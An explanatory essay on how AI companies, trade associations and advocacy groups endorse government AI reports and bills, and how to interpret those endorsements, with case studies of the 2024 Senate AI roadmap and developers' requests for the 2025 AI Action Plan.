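# How AI developers and policy groups endorse government AI reports and legislation

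## What an endorsement is and what it tells others

When a government publishes an AI action plan, expert report or code of practice, or a legislator introduces a bill, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, soon say publicly whether they support it. Their trade associations and various campaign groups do the same. Supporters of the text cite these statements as a sign that the rules are workable, while critics cite them as a sign that industry got what it wanted. Either reading can be right, depending on who made the statement, when they made it, and what they stood to gain.

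An endorsement is a public statement by a named organisation that it supports all or part of a particular report, plan, code or bill. A company that says it favours sensible regulation has not endorsed anything, because it has not named a text. A company can endorse part of a plan, for example by praising its chapter on data centres without mentioning the one on liability. A government AI report is a document of findings or recommendations that a government body issues or commissions. It does not bind anyone, so a company risks little by praising it. Endorsing a bill carries more risk, because the bill can become law and the company may then have to comply with it.

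### Acts that look like endorsements

Companies do several other things that are easy to mistake for support. They submit comments, for example in response to a request for information, an agency's public call for written comments before it decides on a policy. A comment describes what the company wants, often before there is any text to endorse. If the government later adopts half of what the company asked for, that doesn't mean the company endorses the result.

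They also lobby, which means contacting officials or legislators directly to influence a decision. In the United States, companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they took. A company can therefore praise a bill in public while its lobbyists ask for amendments that would severely weaken it, and its disclosures need not reveal this.

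A voluntary commitment is a promise about the company's own conduct. When seven AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, they were not supporting any bill. Signing a code goes further than endorsing it, because the signatory accepts the duties in the code. A company may sign a code it dislikes because staying outside looks riskier, or praise a code and never sign it.

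### Who speaks, and when

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most direct stake and know more about their models than any official does. Trade associations represent the shared interests of the companies that fund them to government. A developer can oppose a bill through its association while staying quiet, or even sounding friendly, under its own name. Advocacy groups are non-profits that argue for policies and do not formally represent companies, whoever funds them. It helps to know who funds them, because a foundation or rich donor may have views on AI or shares in an AI company. But a grant does not prove that the funder chose the group's position, since funders also look for groups that already agree with them.

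Before drafting begins, these organisations can only make requests. Once a draft is out, they can offer conditional support ("yes, if you change section 4"), and a public statement has the most influence on the wording at this stage. By the time a government publishes a final report, the wording is fixed, and an endorsement can only affect what others do with the report, such as whether an agency acts on the recommendations or a legislator turns them into a bill. During a vote, or while a governor decides whether to sign, an endorsement is mostly aimed at people who are still undecided. The date of an endorsement can also be informative. If a company stays silent through three drafts and endorses the fourth, it is worth examining what changed between the third and the fourth.

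### What the endorser can gain

The simplest benefit a company gets from endorsing a report or bill is a better reputation. Officials may remember its support when they next buy software or open an investigation, and some customers prefer a supplier that looks responsible.

A company may also back a weak rule to prevent a stronger one. In a classic letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote the letter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* but point out that scholars have relied on it too heavily, because it records one interested observer's prediction about the commission and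 is not direct evidence of how the commission behaved.

A company may also want one national rule instead of many state rules. It may accept federal duties it would otherwise fight in exchange for preemption, which means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It may expect the rule to cost its rivals more than itself, or it may think the policy is right. A company can have several of these motives at once, and can believe in a rule that also makes it money.

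### Endorsements as shortcuts

Most people who hear of an endorsement have not read the text being endorsed. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) used a survey of California voters facing five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform to study how much that matters. Voters who knew little about the initiatives but had access to a certain widely available shortcut voted much as well-informed voters did. In lecture slides titled *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), Lupia identifies that shortcut as an endorsement by a prominent group or person and explains when such a shortcut should work.

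In the slides' model, a receiver must choose between x and y, and a speaker, who is free to lie, tells her that x is "better" or "worse". She is unsure whether x is better for her, whether the speaker's interests match hers (she puts the probability at c), and whether the speaker knows anything about x (probability k). Leaving aside odd cases in which the words swap meanings, there is one equilibrium in which talk is informative. In it, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if their interests match and lies if they conflict, and the receiver believes what she hears. This equilibrium exists only if c is above one half and k is above zero. For example, if the speaker certainly knows the answer, the receiver starts at even odds, and the stakes are equal either way, then "better" is true with probability c, so she would do well to ignore it when c is below one half.

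A receiver can learn something even from a speaker she suspects if the speaker faces a penalty for lying, someone may check the claim, or speaking takes effort or money. Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins tested these ideas in the laboratory. Subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, and got advice from people who profited either when the subjects were right or when they were wrong. Lupia and McCubbins also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people about prison spending, in which they attributed an opinion to one of two talk-show hosts. Respondents' perceptions of how much they agreed with the host and how much the host knew explained the host's influence better than ideology did.

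In AI policy, an endorser's knowledge (k) is rarely in question, since nobody doubts that a frontier developer knows about frontier models. It is harder to judge whether the endorser shares the audience's interests (c). Legislators face this problem as well as voters, because legislatures consider hundreds or thousands of bills and, according to Lupia, most legislators rely on shortcuts for most of them.

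In a later study, *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters leaving the polls in San Diego in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure made choices indistinguishable from those of voters who knew the basic facts, much as Lupia had found. But neither group matched its votes to its stated preferences any better than voters who knew neither thing. The study covered only one measure in one city, but it suggests that a shortcut such as knowing who opposes a measure can lead people to vote like informed voters without improving their decisions.

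### What to infer from a biased endorser

Legislators usually know something about what a developer wants, and they can put it to use. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is as likely to be weak as strong, and knows from experience that a certain developer endorses 80% of weak bills and 20% of strong ones. The developer endorses this bill. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

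P(weak | endorsed) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Of 100 such bills, 50 are weak and 50 are strong, and the developer endorses 40 of the weak ones and 10 of the strong ones. Since 40 of its 50 endorsements go to weak bills, the legislator should now think the bill is 80% likely to be weak.

What a public statement tells others depends on the developer's habits, and the same statement from a different company can mean the opposite. In the table, the starting odds stay even and only the habits change.

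| The developer's habit | Endorses weak bills | Endorses strong bills | Chance the bill is weak if the developer endorses it | Chance the bill is weak if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers weak rules | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Prefers strong rules | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Does not care about strength | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Endorses nearly everything | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
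| Endorses almost nothing | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

When a company endorses nearly everything, its endorsement shifts the legislator's view by only six points, while its refusal shifts it by 25. If a company endorses almost nothing, its endorsement has more effect than its refusal, because everyone expected it to refuse. This idea underlies Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), which models how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. Calvert showed that it can be rational to seek out an adviser who leans the same way as oneself, even if that adviser's help is no easier to get than anyone else's. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the model to foreign policy and explains why. When a biased adviser unexpectedly recommends against the bias, the decision maker learns of a danger that a neutral adviser could not have signalled as clearly.

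A regulated company's support for a bill can be strong evidence that the bill is weak, though people sometimes assume that such support must count strongly in the bill's favour. The last row of the table shows this for a company that fights almost every bill and then endorses one. But if a legislator has read the bill and can see that it is strong, the company may think the risk is real, or it may expect an advantage that she has not spotted.

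The effect of an endorsement also depends on her initial estimate. If she had thought the bill only 20% likely to be weak, the endorsement in the first example would have raised that to 50%. Endorsements can also cancel each other out. If the bill in the first example is also endorsed by an advocacy group that endorses 80% of strong bills and 20% of weak ones, and the group and the developer decided independently, she is back at even odds on the bill's strength. If they negotiated their positions together, or one funds the other, the second endorsement is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

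These figures also assume that the developer's habits do not change. A company that knows how legislators interpret its endorsements has a reason to endorse a few strong bills to improve its reputation. There is also a limit to how much bias an official should tolerate in exchange for expertise. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader choosing between a politically aligned adviser and one who is better informed but more biased. As the bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful, but past a certain point the leader drops the informed one instead.

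### Endorsements as help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) note in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. Much contact between interest groups and legislators therefore doesn't fit the account so far, in which an endorsement informs someone who is undecided. Trying to persuade allies would be wasted effort. Vote buying doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the prices are absurdly low. One careful study that Hall and Deardorff cite found that farm groups bought votes by raising their contributions by $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and by $130 in 1990.

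Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators are short of time, staff and expertise, and that lobbyists supply these free to allies. They compare this help to a matching grant, since it is worth something only if the legislator puts in work of her own. For example, a lobbyist brings a legislator an idea for an amendment, and she likes it and tells an assistant to drop everything else and work out the details. Her effort shifts towards the issue she and the lobbyist share and away from others, though her opinions have not changed. If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies, leave enemies alone and seldom approach the uncommitted. Non-profits without campaign money or large memberships should still get access to like-minded legislators, because their research is useful. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, agree that the view of lobbying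 as a simple exchange of favours does not fit the evidence well, and take up Hall and Deardorff's alternative.

Hall and Deardorff note that legislators can easily tell which groups share their aims, because groups commit themselves in testimony, in press releases and on their websites. A developer's endorsement is one such commitment, and it tells a bill's sponsor whose staff to call for technical help or a count of likely votes. So when a company and a legislator work closely on a bill, the legislator may well have held her view before they met. The company's help still affects which bills get finished. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion can happen, but claim it is less common than other theories assume.

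### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Sometimes organisations with nothing else in common endorse the same law. The best-known explanation is in Yandle (1983), *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Bruce Yandle, an economist, joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators how to cut costs, but found that people in the affected industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists campaign for on principle and bootleggers support because customers then have nowhere else to buy alcohol. Yandle argued that industry wants regulators to protect it from competition, technological change and losses, and that the most successful efforts to get this protection are tied to a real public concern.

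In AI policy, a safety group might act as the Baptist and a developer as the bootlegger without the two coordinating. Yandle calls the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it leaves out a lot. One company can be both bootlegger and Baptist, and the bootlegger's profit doesn't show whether the law is good.

Yandle's argument builds on George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which treats regulation as a product that firms can acquire from government. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit", though he allowed that it may also be "thrust upon" an industry, in an opening passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018). Carrigan and Coglianese summarise his reasoning in their chapter on the article: businesses have political advantages that let them obtain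 rules which serve their private interests and keep out potential competitors. They also note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", now commonly associated with it, which means that rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses and gives the "designed and operated" line as the main example.

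The part of the theory that comes up most often in arguments about AI is that a fixed cost weighs more heavily on small companies. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $5 million a year on an independent audit, an assessment of its models or safety practices by an outside body. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 25% for one that takes in $20 million, which may put the smaller company out of business. The large company comes out ahead if the rule keeps away competitors who would have taken more than $5 million a year of its profits. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and the US banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman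 argues that a rule can have this effect even when it does some good.

The usual response is to apply a rule only to developers above a threshold of revenue or computing power. If the audit law exempts companies with less than $100 million in revenue, the $20 million company pays nothing and the $500 million company still pays its 1%. The large company then loses its advantage over small rivals and is even at a slight disadvantage. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

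The exemption leaves larger companies with other advantages. Among companies above the threshold, $5 million is 1% of revenue for one that takes in $500 million and 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. A company that grows from $99 million to $101 million takes on a new cost of about 5% of revenue just as it starts to matter as a competitor. A threshold can also cover more companies over time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observes that a threshold based on the characteristics of today's leading models will cover far more models as the technology advances, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate the company rather than the model, and a revenue threshold is closer to that approach.

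A company that already does what a rule requires faces almost no extra cost, while a rival of the same size must hire people and change its procedures. The endorser may also gain credit with customers, preemption of state laws, or the avoidance of a stricter rule, whether or not the rule covers small firms. So a threshold that exempts small firms is a good answer to the charge that a rule would crush start-ups, but it doesn't address the charge that the endorser benefits in other ways.

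### Why a match does not prove capture

If a company asks for a provision in March and the government publishes a text containing it in July, many people would call that regulatory capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues from Stigler and related work that the large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general-purpose law. The prediction about companies is reasonable, but it is harder to show that it has come true in a given case.

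In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter complains that the evidentiary standards in research on capture are "rather low". Several generations of researchers have found that decisions correlate with what the regulated industry wanted, but few have shown that the cause was capture rather than ordinary representation or a rule that happened to suit both the public and the industry. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an economist who noticed that large textile firms stopped pushing to change a cotton dust standard once they had complied with it. He presumed that they liked the barrier it posed to newcomers. He may have been right, but inertia, the difficulty of changing any American regulation, or broad public support would also have left the standard in place.

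In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), Susan Webb Yackee distinguishes influence from capture, which means that outsiders control an agency's decisions. Influence is necessary for capture but not sufficient. A developer that gets one paragraph of a code rewritten has had influence, but calling the code captured would require showing that the developer or its industry determined the outcome and, on the definition given above, that the outcome harmed the public.

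There are at least three possible explanations when a text matches a company's wishes. One is that the company influenced it, meaning officials would have written something else if the company had not spoken. The best evidence of influence is a series of drafts in which the provision appears only after the company asked for it, preferably in the company's own words and against the requests of others. Meeting records and officials' recollections also help. If everyone made the same request, the match is weak evidence that any one of them influenced the text.

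Another is anticipation. Officials may write a text that they expect the company to accept because they fear a veto, a lawsuit or a hostile advertising campaign, and they can do this without meeting the company. The provision is then already in the first draft, so anyone comparing drafts will wrongly conclude that the company had no effect. Evidence of anticipation would include internal memos about how industry would react, or a change in the text after the company changed its known position but before it had asked for anything.

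The remaining explanation is shared belief, where officials and the company reached the same view separately or from the same experts. Evidence for this would include officials who published the view before the company lobbied them, and people with no money at stake who wanted the same provision. Belief also becomes much more plausible if the company keeps defending the provision once it works against its interests, for example by supporting an audit requirement after failing an audit. These explanations can all be partly true of one text, and since private meetings leave few public records, the published drafts are often the only place to start.

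## The US Senate's AI roadmap of 2024

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced that he would lead the effort to write a US law on AI. Senate committees normally gather evidence for a bill at public hearings, but Schumer did not think hearings would be enough. Between September and December 2023, he, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine private meetings with invited guests, called AI Insight Forums. On 15 May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees, and within about a week developers, trade associations and advocacy groups had taken positions on it.

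### The Insight Forums

The guests at the first forum included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published the guest lists. Of the 31 people on the first list, 16 came from technology companies (counting Bill Gates, who no longer ran Microsoft) and three led labour unions. The other 12 came from film and aerospace trade associations, civil rights groups, research organisations and other non-profits.

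The mix of guests varied widely at later forums. Unions supplied five of the 15 guests at the forum on the workforce. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counts two civil society groups and one union among the 21 guests at the last forum, on national security. Over the first seven forums, unions accounted for 13 of 127 guests, or about 10%. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), written by critics of the process, reports that 41% of participants across all nine forums had ties to the tech industry.

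These shares show who had a chance to persuade senators, not who succeeded. At the eighth forum, on extreme risks, Schumer asked each guest how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero coincided "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest. This is one guest's recollection, and Russell had already signed a public letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. The same pattern would appear if people who think there is no risk are more likely to go to work for AI companies.

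Senator Elizabeth Warren objected before the first forum that "tech billionaires" wanted to lobby Congress in private. Schumer replied that the group was "balanced and diverse", according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). He also said, in a speech covered in FedScoop's *Schumer*, that even a company that wants safeguards comes under "huge pressure" to skip them if its competitors do. If he was right, some companies had a reason to want common rules, so it made sense to ask company heads what those rules should be.

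The senators defended the private format as a way to get candid argument between people who seldom meet. Mike Capps, co-founder of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, agreed. He told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, that the senators asked well-informed questions and that nobody was playing to the cameras. He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. As an industry guest, Capps is hardly a neutral witness, but his account doesn't contradict the critics, who mostly complained about who was heard and what the forums achieved.

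### What the senators recommended

Schumer argued that a roadmap should come before a bill because AI was changing too quickly to regulate in a hurry. "We didn't want to rush this," he told the New York Times. Agreement between the parties also mattered because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Republicans controlled the House. Schumer said the group meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, criticized the senators for handing the work back to the committees after a year, even though they had formed the group because AI did not fit within any one committee. Lazzaro also objected that the senators thought regulation could wait but billions in spending could not.

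The roadmap's most definite recommendations were on spending. The senators wanted Congress to raise non-defence AI spending to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. An Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2024) incorrectly gave this as $32 billion over three years. The money would go to research at the science agencies, unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. It would also support the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, which the next administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The senators also backed the CREATE AI Act, which would give NAIRR a basis in law, and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would do the same for the institute.

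The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, not from the forums. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired this government commission, which finished its work in 2021. According to the senators' summary, every guest at the second forum agreed that the government should spend at least that much. Those guests included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but also the head of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and an official of the AFL-CIO union federation. If industry shaped the number, it probably did so earlier, through the commission.

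The roadmap's wording on rules was much softer. The senators supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", but they asked committees only to consider "whether there is a need for additional standards" on liability. They also asked for a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for testing before release. A committee could satisfy either request by discussing the question and deciding not to act.

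### Who praised which parts

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, a guest at the first forum, commended the report and promised to "help bring this roadmap to life", as Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, record. Much of the other industry praise came through trade associations:

- BSA (2024), which represents business software companies including Microsoft, called the focus on innovation "welcome". It praised the privacy law, the risk-based approach, investment in federal standards work and the free flow of data across borders.
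- TechNet, a network of technology executives, applauded "robust funding" for NAIRR and the AI Safety Institute. It also liked the CREATE AI Act, for which it had already lobbied, and measures to attract foreign talent.
- SIIA, the Software & Information Industry Association, found the plan "ambitious yet realistic". It singled out the $32 billion, both bills and the call for legislation on intimate deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images of real people.
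- Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, saw "a significant step forward" and matched four of the roadmap's more than 80 recommendations to the Chamber's own earlier requests: NAIRR, a search for gaps in existing law, CHIPS funding and skilled immigration. The Chamber also complained that the roadmap lacked an international strategy.
- In Chamber of Progress' *Schumer Releases AI Policy Roadmap* (2024), a tech industry coalition praised "a smart approach", the support for NAIRR and the absence of a single federal AI regulator.

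Advocacy groups that worry about advanced AI disagreed about the roadmap. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) applauded it, especially the money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the AI Safety Institute. Tegmark (2024), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, was glad that the senators recognised risks from highly capable systems but wanted binding regulation soon. The Center for AI Policy (2024) said in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that the roadmap "has no destination", since a year of listening had produced no draft legislation.

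### The critics' alternative

The two directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic". They objected that a list of proposals is no substitute for enforceable law, which companies know, and that the $32 billion might strengthen the firms that already dominate AI. They didn't explain how, but a university that receives a grant for computing may well spend it renting machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Supporters of NAIRR would answer that researchers who cannot afford computing at all are worse off without the grant. The grants could help both the researchers and the dominant firms, and the senators' spending list set no condition on which suppliers would get the money.

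On 20 May, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates released the "shadow report" *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They gathered 206 sources on the harms of AI under eleven headings, including racial justice, labour, competition and climate, and demanded enforceable laws on each. They declined to analyse the roadmap in any depth, calling it "futile" to engage with it given how it was produced.

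That choice made the shadow report somewhat less accurate. It claimed that the senators had left out AI's effects on the environment entirely, but in the roadmap they asked committees to mitigate AI's rising energy demand and a federal agency to add data centres to its voluntary energy surveys. The shadow report's complaint about market concentration is better supported, since the senators suggested ways to help start-ups but said almost nothing about the power of the largest firms.

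The critics also pointed to spending on lobbying. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023, though that total covers every subject they lobbied on. The number of organisations lobbying on AI specifically rose from 158 to 460 in a year, according to figures Roll Call took from the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets. Many organisations were therefore trying to influence Congress, but the figures are not enough to identify which sentences of the roadmap they changed, and the senators published no drafts to compare.

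### The House report of December 2024

The House of Representatives ran its own inquiry through a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. They consulted more than 100 people from business, government, universities and law, and published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024. Trade associations, including BSA, welcomed this report too. Its tone was more cautious than the Senate's. The task force set no spending target to match the Senate's $32 billion, and advised Congress to proceed in small steps, to rely on the agencies that already oversee each industry, and to check whether a problem is new before writing a law for it. The members also discussed whether Congress should preempt state AI laws, but did not settle the question.

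### What became law

By the time that report appeared, Schumer's party had lost its Senate majority. The administration that took office in January 2025 soon wrote its own plan, America's AI Action Plan. The table tracks six recommendations that trade associations praised and two that none of the five associations mentioned.

| Recommendation | Praised by | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law against intimate deepfakes | SIIA | Became law in May 2025 as the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
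| $32 billion a year | SIIA | Congress did not provide it for 2025 or 2026 |
| CREATE AI Act | TechNet, SIIA | Did not pass in 2024; sponsors reintroduced it in 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | SIIA | Did not pass in 2024; a new version was still a bill in March 2026 |
| Federal privacy law | BSA | The main bill stalled in the House in June 2024 |
| Easier skilled immigration | TechNet, Richards | No law in that Congress; in 2025 the president put a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas |
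| Liability standards for AI harms | None | No law in that Congress |
| Framework for testing before release | None | No federal requirement by late 2026, though bills such as the FRONTIER Act proposed new duties for developers |

The proposals that industry favoured did slightly better, since one became law and none of the others did, but the difference means little with so few cases. The deepfake law passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and would probably have passed without SIIA's support. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a committee on highly capable future AI. That idea mattered more to safety advocates than to trade associations, and the committee was a small part of what the senators had suggested.

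The Future of AI Innovation Act is a better test because so many organisations pushed for it by name. A Senate committee approved it in the summer of 2024. That October, the technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter in support of the AI Safety Institute (ITI and ARI, 2024). Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, as did the consumer group Public Knowledge and an AI safety centre at Berkeley. Despite this broad support, and although the bill was modest, Congress did not pass it. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce. In March 2026, another technology trade association, CCIA (2026), endorsed the bill's successor.

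Companies escaped new federal duties, and AI Now's directors might reply that the industry wanted this delay. But companies also did not get the research money, the privacy law or the visas they had asked for, and Congress had been slow to regulate technology long before the forums.

### Why the praise cost so little

The expected cost of an endorsement depends on how much it raises the chance of a rule the company doesn't want. Suppose a rule would cost a company $20 million. If the company's support for a bill raises the chance of that rule from 30% to 35%, the expected cost of endorsing is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. If its support for a report that only recommends that committees "consider" the rule raises the chance from 1% to 1.2%, the expected cost is $40,000. The company gains the senators' goodwill immediately and can still fight the details later.

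The roadmap is also easier to endorse because it makes more than 80 recommendations. An association can praise only the five that bring its members money or workers, and the headline will still be that it welcomed the roadmap. Vague wording helps too, because an endorser can support "a risk-based approach" without agreeing with others on what the risks are.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser who attended the second forum, thought it revealing that the roadmap's loudest supporters were those who "benefit the most from inaction", in a statement Miller and Hendrix collected. Their support would be strong evidence that the roadmap was weak only if they would have refused to praise a stronger text. Chamber of Progress might have refused. The day before it welcomed the roadmap, it held a press conference urging Colorado's governor to veto a state AI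 bill that would have bound companies, and it was opposing similarly binding bills in California. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted more regulation, also praised the roadmap, so praise for a text this loose is little evidence of what an organisation would accept in a law.

According to the senators' summary, everyone at the first forum, including Altman, agreed that government had an important role in setting "appropriate guardrails". But Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and, with Microsoft's president and two other executives, urged a hands-off approach.

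## America's AI Action Plan of 2025

The new administration was already writing its own plan when Altman gave that testimony. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and three days later he told his staff to produce an AI action plan. On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information. Officials wrote in the notice (Federal Register, 2025) that the plan would ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", so anyone who replied knew roughly what kind of answer the administration wanted.

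The comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, the federal computing research office that collected the comments, published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The White House (2025) took the volume as a sign of public interest in AI. The number is a poor measure of the balance of opinion, since a submission counts once whether one person or 400 people signed it.

The White House published the 28-page plan on 23 July. It has three parts: speeding up the development and use of AI, building data centres and power supply, and promoting American AI abroad while keeping advanced chips from rivals.

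### What five developers wanted

OpenAI (2025) began by asking for federal preemption of state rules. It cited a count of 781 AI bills in state legislatures and proposed that developers voluntarily let a federal office test their models in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called this protection "part of the incentive" for taking part, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could grant it. The company also wanted the government to defend AI training as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. OpenAI wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not.

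Google (2025) also asked for preemption and for copyright rules that allow training. It argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models, and it opposed any duty to disclose trade secrets. But it wanted the Commerce Department to run voluntary tests for major risks, and hoped other countries would accept the results so that a developer would need to test a model only once.

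Anthropic (2025) wrote mostly about security. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, to hire experts who could test models for dangerous capabilities, and to stop sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to stay within earlier export limits. It also thought developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, a requirement neither OpenAI nor Google proposed. Anthropic suggested a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

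PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Microsoft's requests included a modern electricity grid, permits for data centres and access to government data for training. Meta spent most of its submission on open-weight models, such as its own Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's warning that export controls on such models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use.

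The companies disagreed most about chips, and their positions followed their businesses. In January 2025 the outgoing administration had issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced American chips most of them could import. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, while Google objected to the whole rule because it burdened American cloud companies, as Meyer (2025) explains in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Google and Microsoft rent out computers around the world, so the caps threatened their sales. Anthropic wanted parts of the rule tightened. A buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without any review, and Anthropic thought smugglers would exploit this. Anthropic sells access to models, not chips, so tighter limits would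 have done its business little harm and slowed its Chinese competitors. Its security argument may still be right, but it deserves the same scrutiny as Google's argument about cloud companies or Meta's about open models.

Policy groups disagreed even more. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) called for "permissionless" AI development. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) proposed an alternative to the whole approach. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, asked the government to give priority to open-source models, a request Meta also made separately. On copyright, the News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents publishers, wanted AI companies to obtain voluntary licences. More than 400 Hollywood figures signed a submission against weakening copyright.

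### What they got

The table compares eight requests with *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). "Full" means that officials adopted the main request, even if they left out some details, such as a 50-gigawatt target.

| Request | Who asked | In the plan | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Quicker permits and environmental reviews for data centres, chip factories and energy projects | Full |
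| Federal testing of frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | CAISI to evaluate national security risks together with developers | Full |
| No restrictions on open-weight models | Meta | Release is "fundamentally up to the developer", and government should encourage open models | Full |
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No preemption, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award some funds | Partial |
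| Tighter chip export controls, including on the H20 | Anthropic | Better enforcement and new controls on chipmaking equipment, but nothing on the H20 | Partial |
| Easier federal procurement of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Fewer barriers, but a new condition on political bias | Partial |
| Training on copyrighted work as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Absent |
| Public safety reports from the largest developers | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |

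Officials could not give OpenAI and Google all the preemption of state AI laws they wanted, because preemption requires an act of Congress and the Senate had voted down a moratorium on such laws three weeks earlier. The White House instead wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but that states could still pass "prudent" laws. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, describes this as another attempt to stop states from regulating. The plan does not define "burdensome", so how much it helped developers depended on how agencies would define the term.

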